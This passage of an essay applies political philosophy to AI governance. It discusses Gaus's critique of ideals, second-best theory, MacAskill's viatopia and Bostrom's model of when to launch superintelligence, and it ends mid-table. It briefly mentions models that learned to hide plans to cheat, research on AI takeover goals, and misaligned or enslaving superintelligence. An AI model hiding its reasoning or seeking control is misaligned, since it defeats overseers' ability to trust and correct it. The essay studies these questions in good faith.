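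Arvan finds the same omission in Marx, who condemned exploitation but didn't adequately explain what people should have to bear on the way to communism. He thinks a theory of fair transition might have helped prevent some of the atrocities that later communist leaders committed. To develop such a theory, he adapts a thought experiment from Rawls in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy in society. In Arvan's version, they also take into account that their society is unjust and that reform imposes burdens. He argues that they would want remedies for injustice, distributed equitably.

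Valentini asks what people owe when others refuse to bear their share of a burden. In one example, Sandra is rich and gives her fair share to relieve poverty, but other rich people give nothing. Since she could help many more people at little cost to herself, she should probably give more. In another, Jason could join a protest against the jailing of an activist, but it would succeed only if enough people came, and nobody else plans to go. He would attract hostility and achieve nothing, so it isn't obvious that he has to protest at all. Valentini suggests that people should do what is reasonably within their power. If so, reformers have weak grounds for demanding that a willing few make a sacrifice that works only if nearly everyone makes it.

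### Sacrifice for a future that may never come

Karl Popper and Isaiah Berlin thought that the promise of a perfect society was itself dangerous. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper criticised attempts to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. The work would cause hardship for many years, so the planners would have to ignore or suppress complaints, including those showing that the plan was failing. By the time they finished, people might want something else. He recommended fighting the most urgent evils one at a time, because people agree more readily about misery than about perfection, and small mistakes are easier to correct.

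Popper also had a moral objection. In his lecture *Utopia and Violence* (1947), he said that we must not treat the misery of one generation as a mere means to the happiness of later ones, because every generation passes and each has the same claim to consideration.

Berlin's essay *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988) explains how decent people come to accept terrible sacrifices. If they believe a perfect and permanent society is possible, no sacrifice seems too great. Revolutionaries say the sacrifices are necessary, but Berlin observes that we see only the sacrifices and not the society they were meant to create. He also thought such a society was impossible, because great goods such as liberty and equality conflict and no society can have all of them in full.

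Their objection is strongest where the supposed value of the end state is so large that it outweighs everything else. If someone values a perfect society at a billion units and puts its probability at one in a million, the expected gain is 1,000 units, which on paper would justify 999 units of certain suffering today. But nobody can tell a probability of one in a million from one in a billion in such a case, and at one in a billion the expected gain is only one unit.

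This objection has less force against a limited loss with a definite aim and good evidence behind it. Berlin himself accepted that desperate situations may require extreme measures. Refusing every temporary loss can also sacrifice people who would otherwise have escaped an existing injustice. If every generation has the same claim, as Popper held, people alive today have no right to protect their own comfort by leaving a disaster to their grandchildren.

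### Tests for a transitional cost

These arguments support several tests, which are easiest to see in an example. Suppose a country has just ended a civil war, and its government wants to postpone elections for three years because it fears campaigning would restart the fighting.

1. The loss has to be necessary. If foreign peacekeepers could protect an election next spring, the government should hold it then.
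2. When the loss is one of basic liberty, the aim has to be liberty as well. The government may postpone the vote so that people can later vote without being shot, but not simply to make the economy grow faster.
3. The evidence has to be stronger where the loss is more serious. A short postponement calls for good reasons to expect renewed fighting. Locking up the opposition would call for something close to certainty, if anything could justify it.
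4. The people who lose most must have good reason to accept the terms. Here they are the supporters of parties outside the government, and a share of cabinet posts until the election might win them over.
5. Some acts remain forbidden however good the end state would be. The government may not enslave its former enemies or massacre civilians to secure the peace.
6. The measure must not destroy what people need to reach the end state. If the government spends the three years replacing independent judges and election officials with its own supporters, the vote will be worth little when it comes.
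7. The loss has to be defensible even if the plan fails. If war returns after two years, voters will have gone without representation for nothing, but they can still get it back. A government that executed people for demanding an election could not return what it took from them.

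## Must the end state be known?

It is hard to show that a present loss leads to the end state without knowing what the end state is like. Simmons thought a rough idea of it was enough for the early steps. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), Gerald Gaus argued that even rough ideas of a distant society are unreliable, and that people who follow them will pass up nearly certain improvements.

### Why a step towards the ideal can make things worse

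Gaus starts from the fact that institutions affect one another. In Cosmos + Taxis' *Symposium on Gerald Gaus's The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2018), the political scientist Scott Page illustrates this with a university. It must decide who teaches which class, what professors earn and which students get into which class, and it can make each decision by market, bureaucracy or vote.

Suppose the best arrangement is one where professors vote on who teaches what, a market sets salaries, and fixed rules place students in classes. At present, administrators assign the teaching, a market sets salaries, and students bid for classes with a currency the university issues. The administrators assign the teaching well because they can see from the bids which teachers students want.

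Having professors vote on the teaching instead would make the university more like the best arrangement, as would replacing the bidding with fixed rules, but either change alone does harm. The professors may form blocs and trade votes, and do worse than the well-informed administrators. Under fixed rules, the administrators lose the information that the bidding gave them. Making both changes together would be an improvement.

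Gaus pictures all possible societies as a landscape, with similar societies close together and more just ones higher up. If institutions didn't interact, there would be a single peak, like Mount Fuji, and any society that kept going uphill would reach the top. Interactions create many peaks, and every step from the top of a low one leads down.

Resemblance to the ideal is then a poor guide to how good a society is. Ten policy areas with three options each allow 59,049 arrangements. In Page's example, the best arrangement scores 100, one that differs from it in two areas scores 80, and one that differs in eight scores 90.

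The mathematics comes from Stuart Kauffman's model of genes. Each of N genes is on or off, and its contribution to the organism's fitness depends on K other genes. There is one peak when K is zero, but when every gene depends on all the others, roughly one combination in N is a peak. With 20 genes, that would produce about 50,000 peaks among a million combinations.

Gaus cites fieldwork by Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that the rules within real institutions depend strongly on one another. This supports the general picture but doesn't give a value of K for a whole country.

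Many peaks would not by themselves rule out a descent. As Page notes, if we knew where the highest peak was and how high it stood, the losses on the way would be temporary. But Gaus thinks we can judge only societies close to our own, because our knowledge of institutions comes from societies like ours. We therefore often face what he calls "The Choice" between fairly certain improvements nearby and an ideal we are much less sure of.

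In his own example, a country scores 50 when a bureaucracy provides its public goods and markets do everything else. Democratic socialists want citizens to vote on public goods, incomes and jobs, which they think would score 100. Voting on public goods alone would bring the country closer to that ideal, but its score might fall to 40, because markets would still produce rich people who could corrupt the votes. Letting a bureaucracy set incomes might raise the score to 60, but it would also build up a class of powerful officials and lead away from self-government.

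A socialist who always takes the 60 is not using the ideal, since following it will often mean accepting the 40. Gaus adds that people will almost certainly change their minds about how good the ideal is as they get closer to it.

### Two AI measures that need each other

Suppose a country scores 50 for how well it handles AI. It could limit its own developers, sign a verified agreement that binds foreign ones, or do both.

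| | No foreign agreement | Verified foreign agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No domestic limits | 50 | 45 |
| Domestic limits | 40 | 80 |

If a country only limits its own developers, less careful foreign developers take the lead. If it only joins the agreement, it has to admit inspectors, who find that its companies are under no restraint, and the agreement starts to break down. A government that takes only steps that help immediately will therefore take neither and stay at 50.

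If the government starts with domestic limits and the agreement follows with probability p, the expected score is 80p + 40(1 − p). This is more than 50 only if p is above one quarter. (The chance may also depend on which measure comes first.)

The same calculation shows how much the government has to know about the end state. If the two measures together are worth V, starting with the limits is worthwhile when p is greater than 10/(V − 40). If V is 60, the chance of agreement has to be above one half, and if V is 55, above two thirds. If V is 50 or less, no chance is high enough. So a government confident that the chance is at least 60 per cent only needs to be sure that V is 60 or more. It doesn't have to know V exactly, or whether some third arrangement would score 100.

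Gaus could reply that both numbers are guesses. He thinks we face Knightian uncertainty about distant societies, meaning that we have no basis for assigning probabilities. But this end state is only two changes away, and countries already have experience of arms inspections. His argument is stronger against plans that need many changes at once. A government choosing among 20 institutions could change any of 190 pairs together, or any of 4,845 groups of four.

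Making both changes at once would avoid the dip. The government could pass limits that take effect on the same day as the agreement, though it would lose any influence it might have gained by going first.

### Gaus's critics

In the symposium, Wiens objects to the landscape picture itself. In his model, we rank possible societies by how good they are, set aside those that break the constraints we face, and choose the best of the rest. The choice does not depend on how similar the societies are to one another.

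In his reply in the Cosmos + Taxis symposium, Gaus compares reformers to a manufacturer who can't rank every possible version of a product because she has no designs for most of them. She starts from what she makes now and assigns most of her research teams small improvements. If she did only that, she might end up with a perfect recorder for Betamax, Sony's obsolete video format. She may therefore want a few teams to try something radically different, even though they have only hunches to go on.

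Gaus leaves room for bold experiments. But when a manufacturer's experiment fails, customers still have the old product, whereas a national policy that makes things worse at first does so for everyone in the country. The closest equivalent to a manufacturer's experiment in AI policy would be for one company or region to try a measure first, like the explorers Hendrix wanted to send ahead.

The philosophers Blain Neufeld and Lori Watson defend Rawls in the same symposium and stress that the institutions of an ideal society must be able to coexist. Gaus agrees but thinks this isn't enough, since institutions that can coexist may still interact badly.

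Page, drawing on his work with the economist Lu Hong, is more optimistic. People who classify societies differently also disagree about which ones are close by. Someone who regards official control of incomes as halfway to democratic control would see the step to 60 in Gaus's example as progress towards the ideal, so she would face no dilemma. If a group has enough different viewpoints, then at every peak except the highest, somebody will see a way up.

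Gaus accepts that such people can help one another, and recommends an open society in which groups with rival ideals live together and learn from each other. He also thinks that the more unusual a person's viewpoint is, the harder it is for others to judge her suggestions. Page replies that the more strongly institutions interact, the longer the leaps a society has to judge, and longer leaps are harder to judge. An open society might therefore never leave a low peak.

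Page also observes that the landscape changes as science and technology advance, and he takes this as another reason to look for improvements nearby. For AI, it also means that staying put may not be safe. Suppose the country's score would soon fall from 50 to 35 without either measure, but domestic limits alone would still hold it at 40. The limits are then better than the baseline even if no agreement ever follows. This makes the Choice much easier, because the same measure is both a local improvement and a step towards the end state.

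### The theorem of second best

Economists found a related difficulty in the 1950s. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) quotes an illustration by the philosopher Robert Goodin. Your ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce, but the dealer has none. You may well prefer a one-year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, although the Ford matches your ideal on two of three points and the Mercedes matches it on none.

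The economic version concerns prices. *Assessing Ideal Theories* (Wiens 2015) gives an example in which a pound of apples costs $3 to produce and sells for $3, and a pound of bananas costs $1 and sells for $1. A coconut costs $1.50 to produce, but a monopoly sells it for $3. Shoppers therefore treat a coconut as equal to a pound of apples, although the economy could produce two coconuts for the cost of a pound of apples. As a result, they buy too many apples and too few coconuts.

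In an efficient market, each price equals the cost of producing one more unit. That rule still holds for apples and bananas, but the third fruit sells for double its cost. Suppose the government taxed apples up to $6 and bananas up to $2, so that they also sold for double their cost, and returned the revenue to everyone in equal shares. Shoppers would again compare the fruits by their relative production costs. As long as the higher prices didn't change how much people work, breaking the rule in all three markets would be better than the obvious policy of keeping it for apples and bananas.

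In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general theorem for cases where nobody can correct the wrong ratio. If one condition of the best outcome remains unmet, the best outcome still available may not meet the other conditions. Their own summary went further, claiming that this outcome can be reached *only* by departing from all the other conditions. Wiens notes that they did not prove this, and that in special cases meeting the other conditions is still best. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), Lipsey draws the more modest lesson that the effect of any one policy change on welfare depends on its context.

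The theorem covers fewer cases than its reputation suggests. It applies only when the relevant features vary continuously and compete with one another, as hours of work and hours of walking in the forest compete for the same day. The value of one feature must also depend on the amounts of the others. The two AI measures illustrate a similar point, but the theorem does not apply to them because each is either present or absent.

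The blog post *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* adds that the result concerns the rates at which we should trade one feature for another. The best attainable state may therefore contain the same amount of some feature as the ideal.

The post also argues that aiming close to the ideal may be right after all if we measure closeness by things that are good in themselves. Nobody values silver paint for its own sake, so if the buyer wants comfort and quiet, the black Mercedes is the closest car to the Rolls.

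The theorem applies when one of the principles that describe the ideal remains unsatisfied, whatever the reason. Wiens shows that philosophers have therefore been wrong to use it against Rawls on the ground that his assumptions about society, such as citizens with a sense of justice, don't hold in the real world. The theorem doesn't count against pursuing an ideal that we can reach in full, but it undermines the common fallback that getting part of the way is better than nothing.

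An AI policy plan with five parts can therefore do harm if governments carry out only three. Its supporters have to show either that governments are likely to carry out all five or that three would still be worth having.

### Utopia, protopia and viatopia

Few people have proposed an end state for AI constraints in any detail. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that without a positive vision of life after superintelligence, market forces and rivalry between states will determine the outcome, which will probably be much worse than it could have been.

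The traditional kind of vision is a utopia, a design for the ideal society. MacAskill rejects utopianism because each generation has been sure of its own design and later generations have found it appalling. He expects our descendants to feel the same about ours.

The opposite approach is protopianism, a word from the futurist Kevin Kelly. Protopians identify the most urgent present problems and solve them one at a time, much as Popper recommended. MacAskill sees a lot in its favour but thinks it will fail when many huge problems arrive together. Disease is an urgent reason to speed AI up, and the lack of security and coordination is an urgent reason to slow it down. A list of urgent problems doesn't show which reason matters more, and people who work from one may take quick gains that harm the distant future.

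MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia instead, an intermediate state from which society is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares it to a teenager's education, which keeps her options open before she knows what she wants to do. One version is the long reflection, which he has promoted with the philosopher Toby Ord. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take its time to debate what a good life is and what kind of society would be best.

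Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests equivalents for whole societies, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He thinks a viatopia should also keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, make decisions in a way that lets better arguments win over time, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. He calls the list provisional.

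### Does viatopia escape Gaus's problem?

We don't need to know whether the best future is socialist or libertarian to know that a nuclear war would ruin both. People who disagree about the end state can therefore agree on some preparations, and they can recognise most of those without predicting the distant future.

The same difficulty arises in judging whether a society is "on track", because we have to predict how it will develop over generations under institutions that nobody has seen working together. During a long reflection, for example, governments would have to prevent war and hold back dangerous technology for a very long time without stifling debate. Such a society is about as different from ours as many utopias are, so in this case MacAskill has mostly moved Gaus's problem from the end state to an intermediate stage.

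The goods on his list also interact. Advanced technology is valuable if countries can avoid war, but otherwise it gives them better weapons. Stability protects bad arrangements as well as good ones, and may close off futures that people wanted to keep open. A society could gain another item on the list and be worse off, as in the university and fruit examples.

MacAskill also compares viatopia to higher ground, which lost travellers should climb to get a view even if they don't know where they are going. This works for travellers because they can come down again, but a society that became rich by handing its economy to AI systems might not be able to take it back.

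Another objection is that protopians already want peace, knowledge, prosperity and safety, so aiming at viatopia may not change what anyone does. But the two approaches can lead to different decisions when the quickest remedy for a present problem removes a later choice. Suppose an AI system could clear a country's backlog of court cases within a year, but the country would then stop training judges, and after a generation could no longer run its courts without the system. Someone who looks only for the most urgent problem would use the system anyway, while someone who aims at viatopia would keep training judges, even if this meant paying for them or waiting longer for verdicts.

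A protopian of Popper's kind might also refuse, since he prefers mistakes that people can correct. Viatopia therefore differs little in practice from careful protopianism. Viatopia's main advantage is that it treats the loss of future options as a harm from the start.

The definition also fits very different societies. One could argue that competitive markets are already the best viatopia, because they let a good future emerge without anyone designing it. Governments would only have to prevent any one superintelligent system from becoming a monopoly, and to tax activities that harm others. Economic theory gives this argument only limited support. In theory, markets without monopolies or untaxed harms reach a point where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, but at that point one person could be living in luxury while eight billion live in misery. Much would depend on how governments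 redistributed wealth, so two people who both wanted viatopia could disagree about most of the important laws.

### Are ideals for AI dangerous?

In a 2018 research agenda, Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, identified "AI ideal governance" as a field, the study of what institutions and norms for AI should eventually look like. Critics fear, as Karl Popper and Isaiah Berlin did, that an inspiring goal will make people careless about the harm they do while pursuing it.

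They also doubt that one design could suit everybody. Nozick listed dozens of very different people, among them Socrates, Elizabeth Taylor, the Buddha and "you, and your parents", and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. Defenders answer that an ideal for AI can deal with institutions and leave private life alone. An account of who should license powerful models, for instance, doesn't have to cover how people should spend their evenings.

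Defenders add that people can revise an ideal as they learn. This answers the charge of rigidity well, but it doesn't help those who have already made sacrifices for the earlier version. If a country accepts ten bad years for an end state and rejects that end state in year eight, it can't get those years back. The deeper and longer the dip, the more people need to get right about the end state before they start.

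Even a rough ideal can be useful, though. We should build systems that work alongside people if we want AI to take over only tedious jobs, but prepare something like a universal basic income if we want it to do all the work. The details of the ideal hardly affect this choice.

A detailed picture of the end state would probably seem bizarre to us even if it were accurate. A medieval monk would have been baffled by a description of a secular democracy in which women vote and people talk through glowing machines, and he could hardly have judged whether it was just. Gaus would say that we are just as poorly placed to judge a description of the end state.

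### Aligning models without an ideal

Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, argues that AI developers already work without an ideal. Early programmers had to write rules in advance, such as one that marks an email as spam if it contains "lottery winner", "click here" and "urgent". To build a moral machine that way, they would have needed a full account of right and wrong. Developers now ask people which of two answers is better, train the model towards the preferred answers and correct serious harms as they find them. Pattison concludes that current alignment is "overwhelmingly non-ideal in character", and that its success counts against philosophers who think we can't measure progress without an ideal.

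Pattison is right that comparisons can guide improvement. But always choosing the better of two nearby options can lead a developer to a point where no small change helps, even if a much better option exists further away. Good results so far don't show how good that point will be. The OpenAI models that learned to hide their plans to cheat also improved at first. Pattison himself expects ideals to become useful again for long-term planning, for duties to do good as well as avoid harm, and for models that serve several cultures.

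People also need some idea of what they want before they can say which answer is better. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes three ideals in alignment research: that a model does what its developer intends, that it behaves well in real settings by some outside standard, and that very advanced systems do not pursue goals that would lead them to take over. It argues that developers can't always pursue all three together. For example, a model that does whatever its developer intends will behave badly whenever the developer intends something bad.

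Other writers think AI ethics has relied too much on ideals. *Ideal theory in AI ethics* (2020) argues that several influences on the field set a low bar for achievement, so scholars settle for the limited analysis that ideal theory offers. It recommends paying more attention to the real conditions in which technology operates.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes a sensible middle position, in which reformers begin with actual injustices and treat an ideal as a hypothesis about how to solve them, which experience may refute. The government in the earlier example could treat its score of 80 as such a hypothesis. Since it expects to fall to 40 first, it would learn little from a bad year under domestic limits and more from whether foreign governments were starting to admit inspectors. It could decide before imposing the limits how many refusals would change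 its mind.

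## How long a delay is worth its cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from old age and illness. If superintelligence could cure both, people it could have saved would die during each day of delay, even if researchers used the day to make the launch safer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, best known for warning about human extinction, has tried to calculate how long people should wait to launch it.

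*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. Other writers had compared it to Russian roulette, which a person can safely refuse to play. A patient who refuses the surgery will die of the disease, though she may benefit from waiting for a better surgeon if she doesn't wait too long.

Bostrom counts only what happens to people alive now. He leaves future generations for later work, and says his results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

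### Now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He estimates that the average person would live another 40 years without it, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30.

He supposes that if the launch succeeds, new medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the level of a healthy person in her early twenties. Someone who faces the same small risk m every year can expect to live another 1/m years, or about 1,400 years in this case.

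Now suppose that the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent.

This figure depends on the assumed 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the launch would raise life expectancy only if x were below a third. Bostrom's formula also accounts for quality of life. If those 60 years were twice as good as life today, the limit on x would rise to two thirds.

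Even with 1,400 years to gain, launching at a 97 per cent risk would be foolish if the risk would fall to 50 per cent by next year. Bostrom therefore considers when to launch.

### When to launch

In his timing model, people face a yearly risk of death m₀ before the launch and a lower risk m₁ after it. Launch risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate k as safety research advances, so after t years it is p₀e^(−kt). If it falls by 10 per cent a year, k = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

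If the launch happens at time t, a person's expected remaining years are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt)) / m₁

The first part is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second part is the chance that she is still alive at the launch, times the chance that it works, times the 1/m₁ years she could then expect to live.

To find the best time, we can compare what she gains and loses by waiting a little longer. Let p be the launch risk at that moment. For each year of extra waiting, at the current rates:

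- She lives through the wait, which is worth 1 year.
- Launch risk falls by kp, which is worth kp/m₁ years.
- She has a chance m₀ of dying before the launch, which would have been worth (1 − p)/m₁ years to her.

She should stop waiting when the two gains no longer exceed the loss:

1 + kp/m₁ = m₀(1 − p)/m₁

Multiplying by m₁ and solving for p gives the threshold:

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

People should launch when the risk has fallen to this level, or at once if it is already lower. Bostrom's own solution gives the date instead:

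t = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)]

The two agree, because this is how long launch risk takes to fall from p₀ to the threshold.

With m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400, a starting risk of 50 per cent gives these results:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Expected years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 700 |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 774 |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 910 |
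| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% | 1,059 |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 1,231 |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 1,330 |

Very fast progress shortens the worthwhile delay because researchers soon finish most of the work. If risk starts at 50 per cent and falls 90 per cent a year, it is 5 per cent after one year and 0.5 per cent after two, which leaves little to gain from waiting longer.

When progress is very slow, a shorter delay is justified because waiting reduces risk so little. If risk falls 1 per cent a year, a year's delay lowers it from 50 per cent to 49.5 per cent, a gain of half a percentage point. But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, half of whom would have survived an immediate launch, so the delay loses 1.25 points. If risk fell 10 per cent a year, the same delay would gain 5 points and still lose 1.25.

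If the starting risk is 50 per cent, the best wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when risk falls by between 7 and 8 per cent a year. A longer wait is worthwhile only if the starting risk is higher. If it is 99 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best wait is 35 years.

Someone who repeats the calculation later will get the same launch date if people's yearly risk of death and the pace of research stay as expected. For example, after five years at 10 per cent, launch risk is about 30 per cent and the remaining wait is 4.4 years.

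Amodei's hope for an extra year or two also fits the model if launch risk starts at about 21 to 23 per cent and falls 10 per cent a year. But nobody has measured launch risk or how fast it is falling, so people who accept the rest of the model could reasonably choose to launch now or to wait for most of a decade.

### How many people die in the meantime

The model probably exaggerates the deaths during a short delay. Its constant risk of 1/40 means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. In reality, about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8 per cent of the world's roughly 8 billion people. The average person has about 40 years left, but most of her risk of dying comes near the end of that time.

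The harm from waiting another year depends on how many people die in that year. If we replace m₀ with 0.8 per cent and let launch risk fall 10 per cent a year, the threshold is about 6 per cent. Launch risk would take about 20 years to fall that far from 50 per cent. The best date is earlier than that, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but later than 9.4 years.

The correction matters even more when safety improves slowly. If safety improves at 1 per cent a year, the correction lowers the threshold from 69 per cent to about 40 per cent, so people facing a 50 per cent risk should no longer launch at once.

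Medical progress without superintelligence would also lower the risk of dying during a delay. Bostrom imagines us becoming confident that ageing will slow by 90 per cent within five years. We could then wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of death than we now face in ten. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away.

The world could also become more dangerous during the wait, for example if weaker AI systems help people make biological weapons. Doubling the yearly risk of death in his basic model, from 1/40 to 1/20, shortens the wait from 9.4 years to 4.3.

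### Impatience and better lives

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as next year. Many people care less about later years simply because they are later, and Bostrom allows for this with a yearly discount rate ρ. The threshold becomes

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k + ρ)

A higher discount rate lowers the threshold and so lengthens the wait. For a starting risk of 50 per cent, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* add these waits to the undiscounted ones:

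| Discount rate | Wait if risk falls 10% a year | Wait if risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | None |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 3.0 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 55.7 years |

Discounting has this effect because most of the benefit of a launch lies centuries away. At a 3 per cent discount rate, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years people can already expect are worth about 18. A successful launch then makes life less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times as valuable. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

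Bostrom concludes that discounting rarely leads to very long delays unless the rate is quite high. This is fair when safety improves quickly. But when it improves by 1 per cent a year, his medium discount rate of 3 per cent changes the result from an immediate launch to a delay of 29 years, by which time many people now alive would be dead.

If superintelligence also makes life better, people have a reason to hurry. If life after the launch is twice as good and people discount the future at 3 per cent, the wait of 11.3 years falls to 6.7, and the wait of 29.1 years falls to zero.

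Impatience can now shorten the wait rather than lengthen it, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. If risk falls 10 per cent a year, the wait is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5 per cent and 5.7 years at 5 per cent.

Even an infinitely good life wouldn't justify launching however high the risk. In this example, people would still wait about 3.6 years, because until then each year of research would raise their chance of reaching that life by more than the risk of dying that year would lower it.

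### How much risk people will accept

Few people would toss a coin for double their remaining life if tails meant immediate death. Bostrom models this reluctance by making each extra year add a little less value than the one before. In his main version, the value of a life is proportional to its quality-adjusted, discounted length raised to the power 0.74.

A life 35 times as long is then worth about 14 times as much. That adjustment alone lowers the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never only from 97 to 93 per cent. In the timing example where life after the launch is twice as good and people discount at 3 per cent, it lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to about 8.4.

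The power of 0.74 comes from research on how people value health and length of life. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss for double her remaining life but accept it for a little over two and a half times her remaining life. With 40 years left, she would accept a coin toss between dying today and living another 102 years. Many people would surely refuse that, so the model may still understate how cautious they are.

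### The old, the sick and the young

People with less time left have more reason to hurry. The undiscounted rule gives the following waits when launch risk starts at 50 per cent and falls 10 per cent a year:

| Expected years left without superintelligence | Best wait | Launch risk by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 50% |
| 10 | 4 months | 48% |
| 20 | 4.3 years | 32% |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 19% |
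| 60 | 12.7 years | 13% |

A patient with five years left to live would want to launch the AI today, but a young woman with 60 years left would want to wait more than 12 years for a much safer launch, and the patient will probably be dead by then.

The real conflict is even greater, because assuming a constant yearly risk of death is especially inaccurate for young people. A healthy 20-year-old already has about the same chance of dying next year as everyone in the model has after a successful launch. She could wait decades before her own risk of death became a good reason to launch sooner.

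People in poverty or misery also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom argues that a society should therefore launch sooner if it gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Poor countries have younger populations, but he notes that people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

But it isn't obvious who is worst off. An 80-year-old has fewer years left than a child, yet she has already had a long life. If we think everyone should have about 70 years and that years beyond that matter much less, the child has the stronger claim and the launch should come later.

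Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks years after 70 seem less valuable mainly because they now bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to live, but it doesn't show that it is acceptable for them to risk a child's next 70 years to do so.

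A grandmother may prefer a later AI launch for her grandchildren's sake, while her children may prefer an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom expects these preferences to roughly cancel out.

### What life expectancy leaves out

Häggström, the mathematician who considered Anthropic's 14-day wait far too short, writes in *Full speed ahead!* that the thought of policymakers reading Bostrom's paper gives him nightmares. He holds this view even though he is 58 and, by Bostrom's reasoning, should be in more of a hurry than most people.

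Häggström objects that this approach puts well-being in place of what people actually want. He thinks that if most people were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would reject even 1 per cent and find the question bizarre. Many people care about the survival of humanity, or want to go on living in a world they understand. One could reply that they are confused about their own interests, but Häggström considers acting on that reply, at a high risk of killing them, an unappealing kind of paternalism.

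Häggström also notes that Bostrom says nothing about consent. This is a serious gap in the comparison with surgery, since a surgeon needs the patient's agreement. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he wants the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

Someone who dies during a delay has not agreed to it either, so consent alone can't settle the matter. But a delay leaves people with the risks of death they already face, while a launch may kill billions of people who would otherwise have lived for decades. A developer who imposes that new danger needs people's permission more than one who declines to build a possible cure.

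Häggström objects most sharply to Bostrom's disclaimer that he is only exploring one point of view. Bostrom argues at length that launching early is good for people now alive, and can then answer critics by pointing to the disclaimer. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when attacked. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving future generations until later.

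Häggström's worry about how people will use the paper is reasonable. The disclaimer is clear, and philosophers often study one moral view at a time, but readers will remember the surgery comparison and the 97 per cent figure better than the qualifications.

Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says that launch risk can also stand for the share of people a launch is expected to kill. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97 per cent of humanity and let the other 3 per cent live 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, more than the 40 expected without a launch, so the launch is the better choice under the simple model, even though almost everyone would call it mass murder.

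The model gives the same score to a launch that would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and one with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. The second is worse for anyone who cares at all about the future of humanity, because survivors of the first could have children and rebuild. It therefore seems odd to reject the first with horror and accept the second.

The separateness of persons is a much stronger objection when 97 per cent die so that 3 per cent can flourish than when everyone lives or dies together. In the second case, nobody gains from anyone else's death, and each person runs the risk for her own benefit. But a shared gamble is only fair if people have agreed to it. The example therefore shows that higher life expectancy isn't enough to make a launch acceptable, and Bostrom doesn't claim that it is.

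The model also assumes that everyone shares the benefits. If only one person in ten received the new medicine and the rest kept their 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. The launch would raise the average at any risk up to 77 per cent, even though nine people in ten would bear that risk and gain no extra years.

Bostrom notes that some people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, which would make a launch less dangerous than in the model, where failure kills everyone. But a few people might also use an obedient system to enslave the rest, and inescapable servitude could be worse than death. The model omits this outcome, so its results could favor a launch that even a purely selfish person should refuse.

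### Counting future generations

More than two decades earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered how much we lose by delay if we also count people who don't yet exist. He estimated that our local supercluster of galaxies could support about 10²³ biological humans at a time. More than 10 trillion potential lives would then be lost for every second we delay settling it.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though the argument seems to favour speed overwhelmingly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny share of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. If that future lasts a billion years, 1 per cent of it is 10 million years. He therefore wrote that reducing the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

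Häggström finds the 2026 paper's focus on living people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. But Bostrom had already written in 2003 that someone who cares only about people who exist, or who will exist anyway, must balance speed against safety. The 2026 model works out that balance in detail.

Most people probably care about future generations to some extent, without valuing every possible life in the supercluster as much as their own. The timing model shows what this concern would cost them. These figures again assume that launch risk starts at 50 per cent and falls 10 per cent a year:

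| Wait | Launch risk by then | Expected years of life for people now alive |
|---|---|---|
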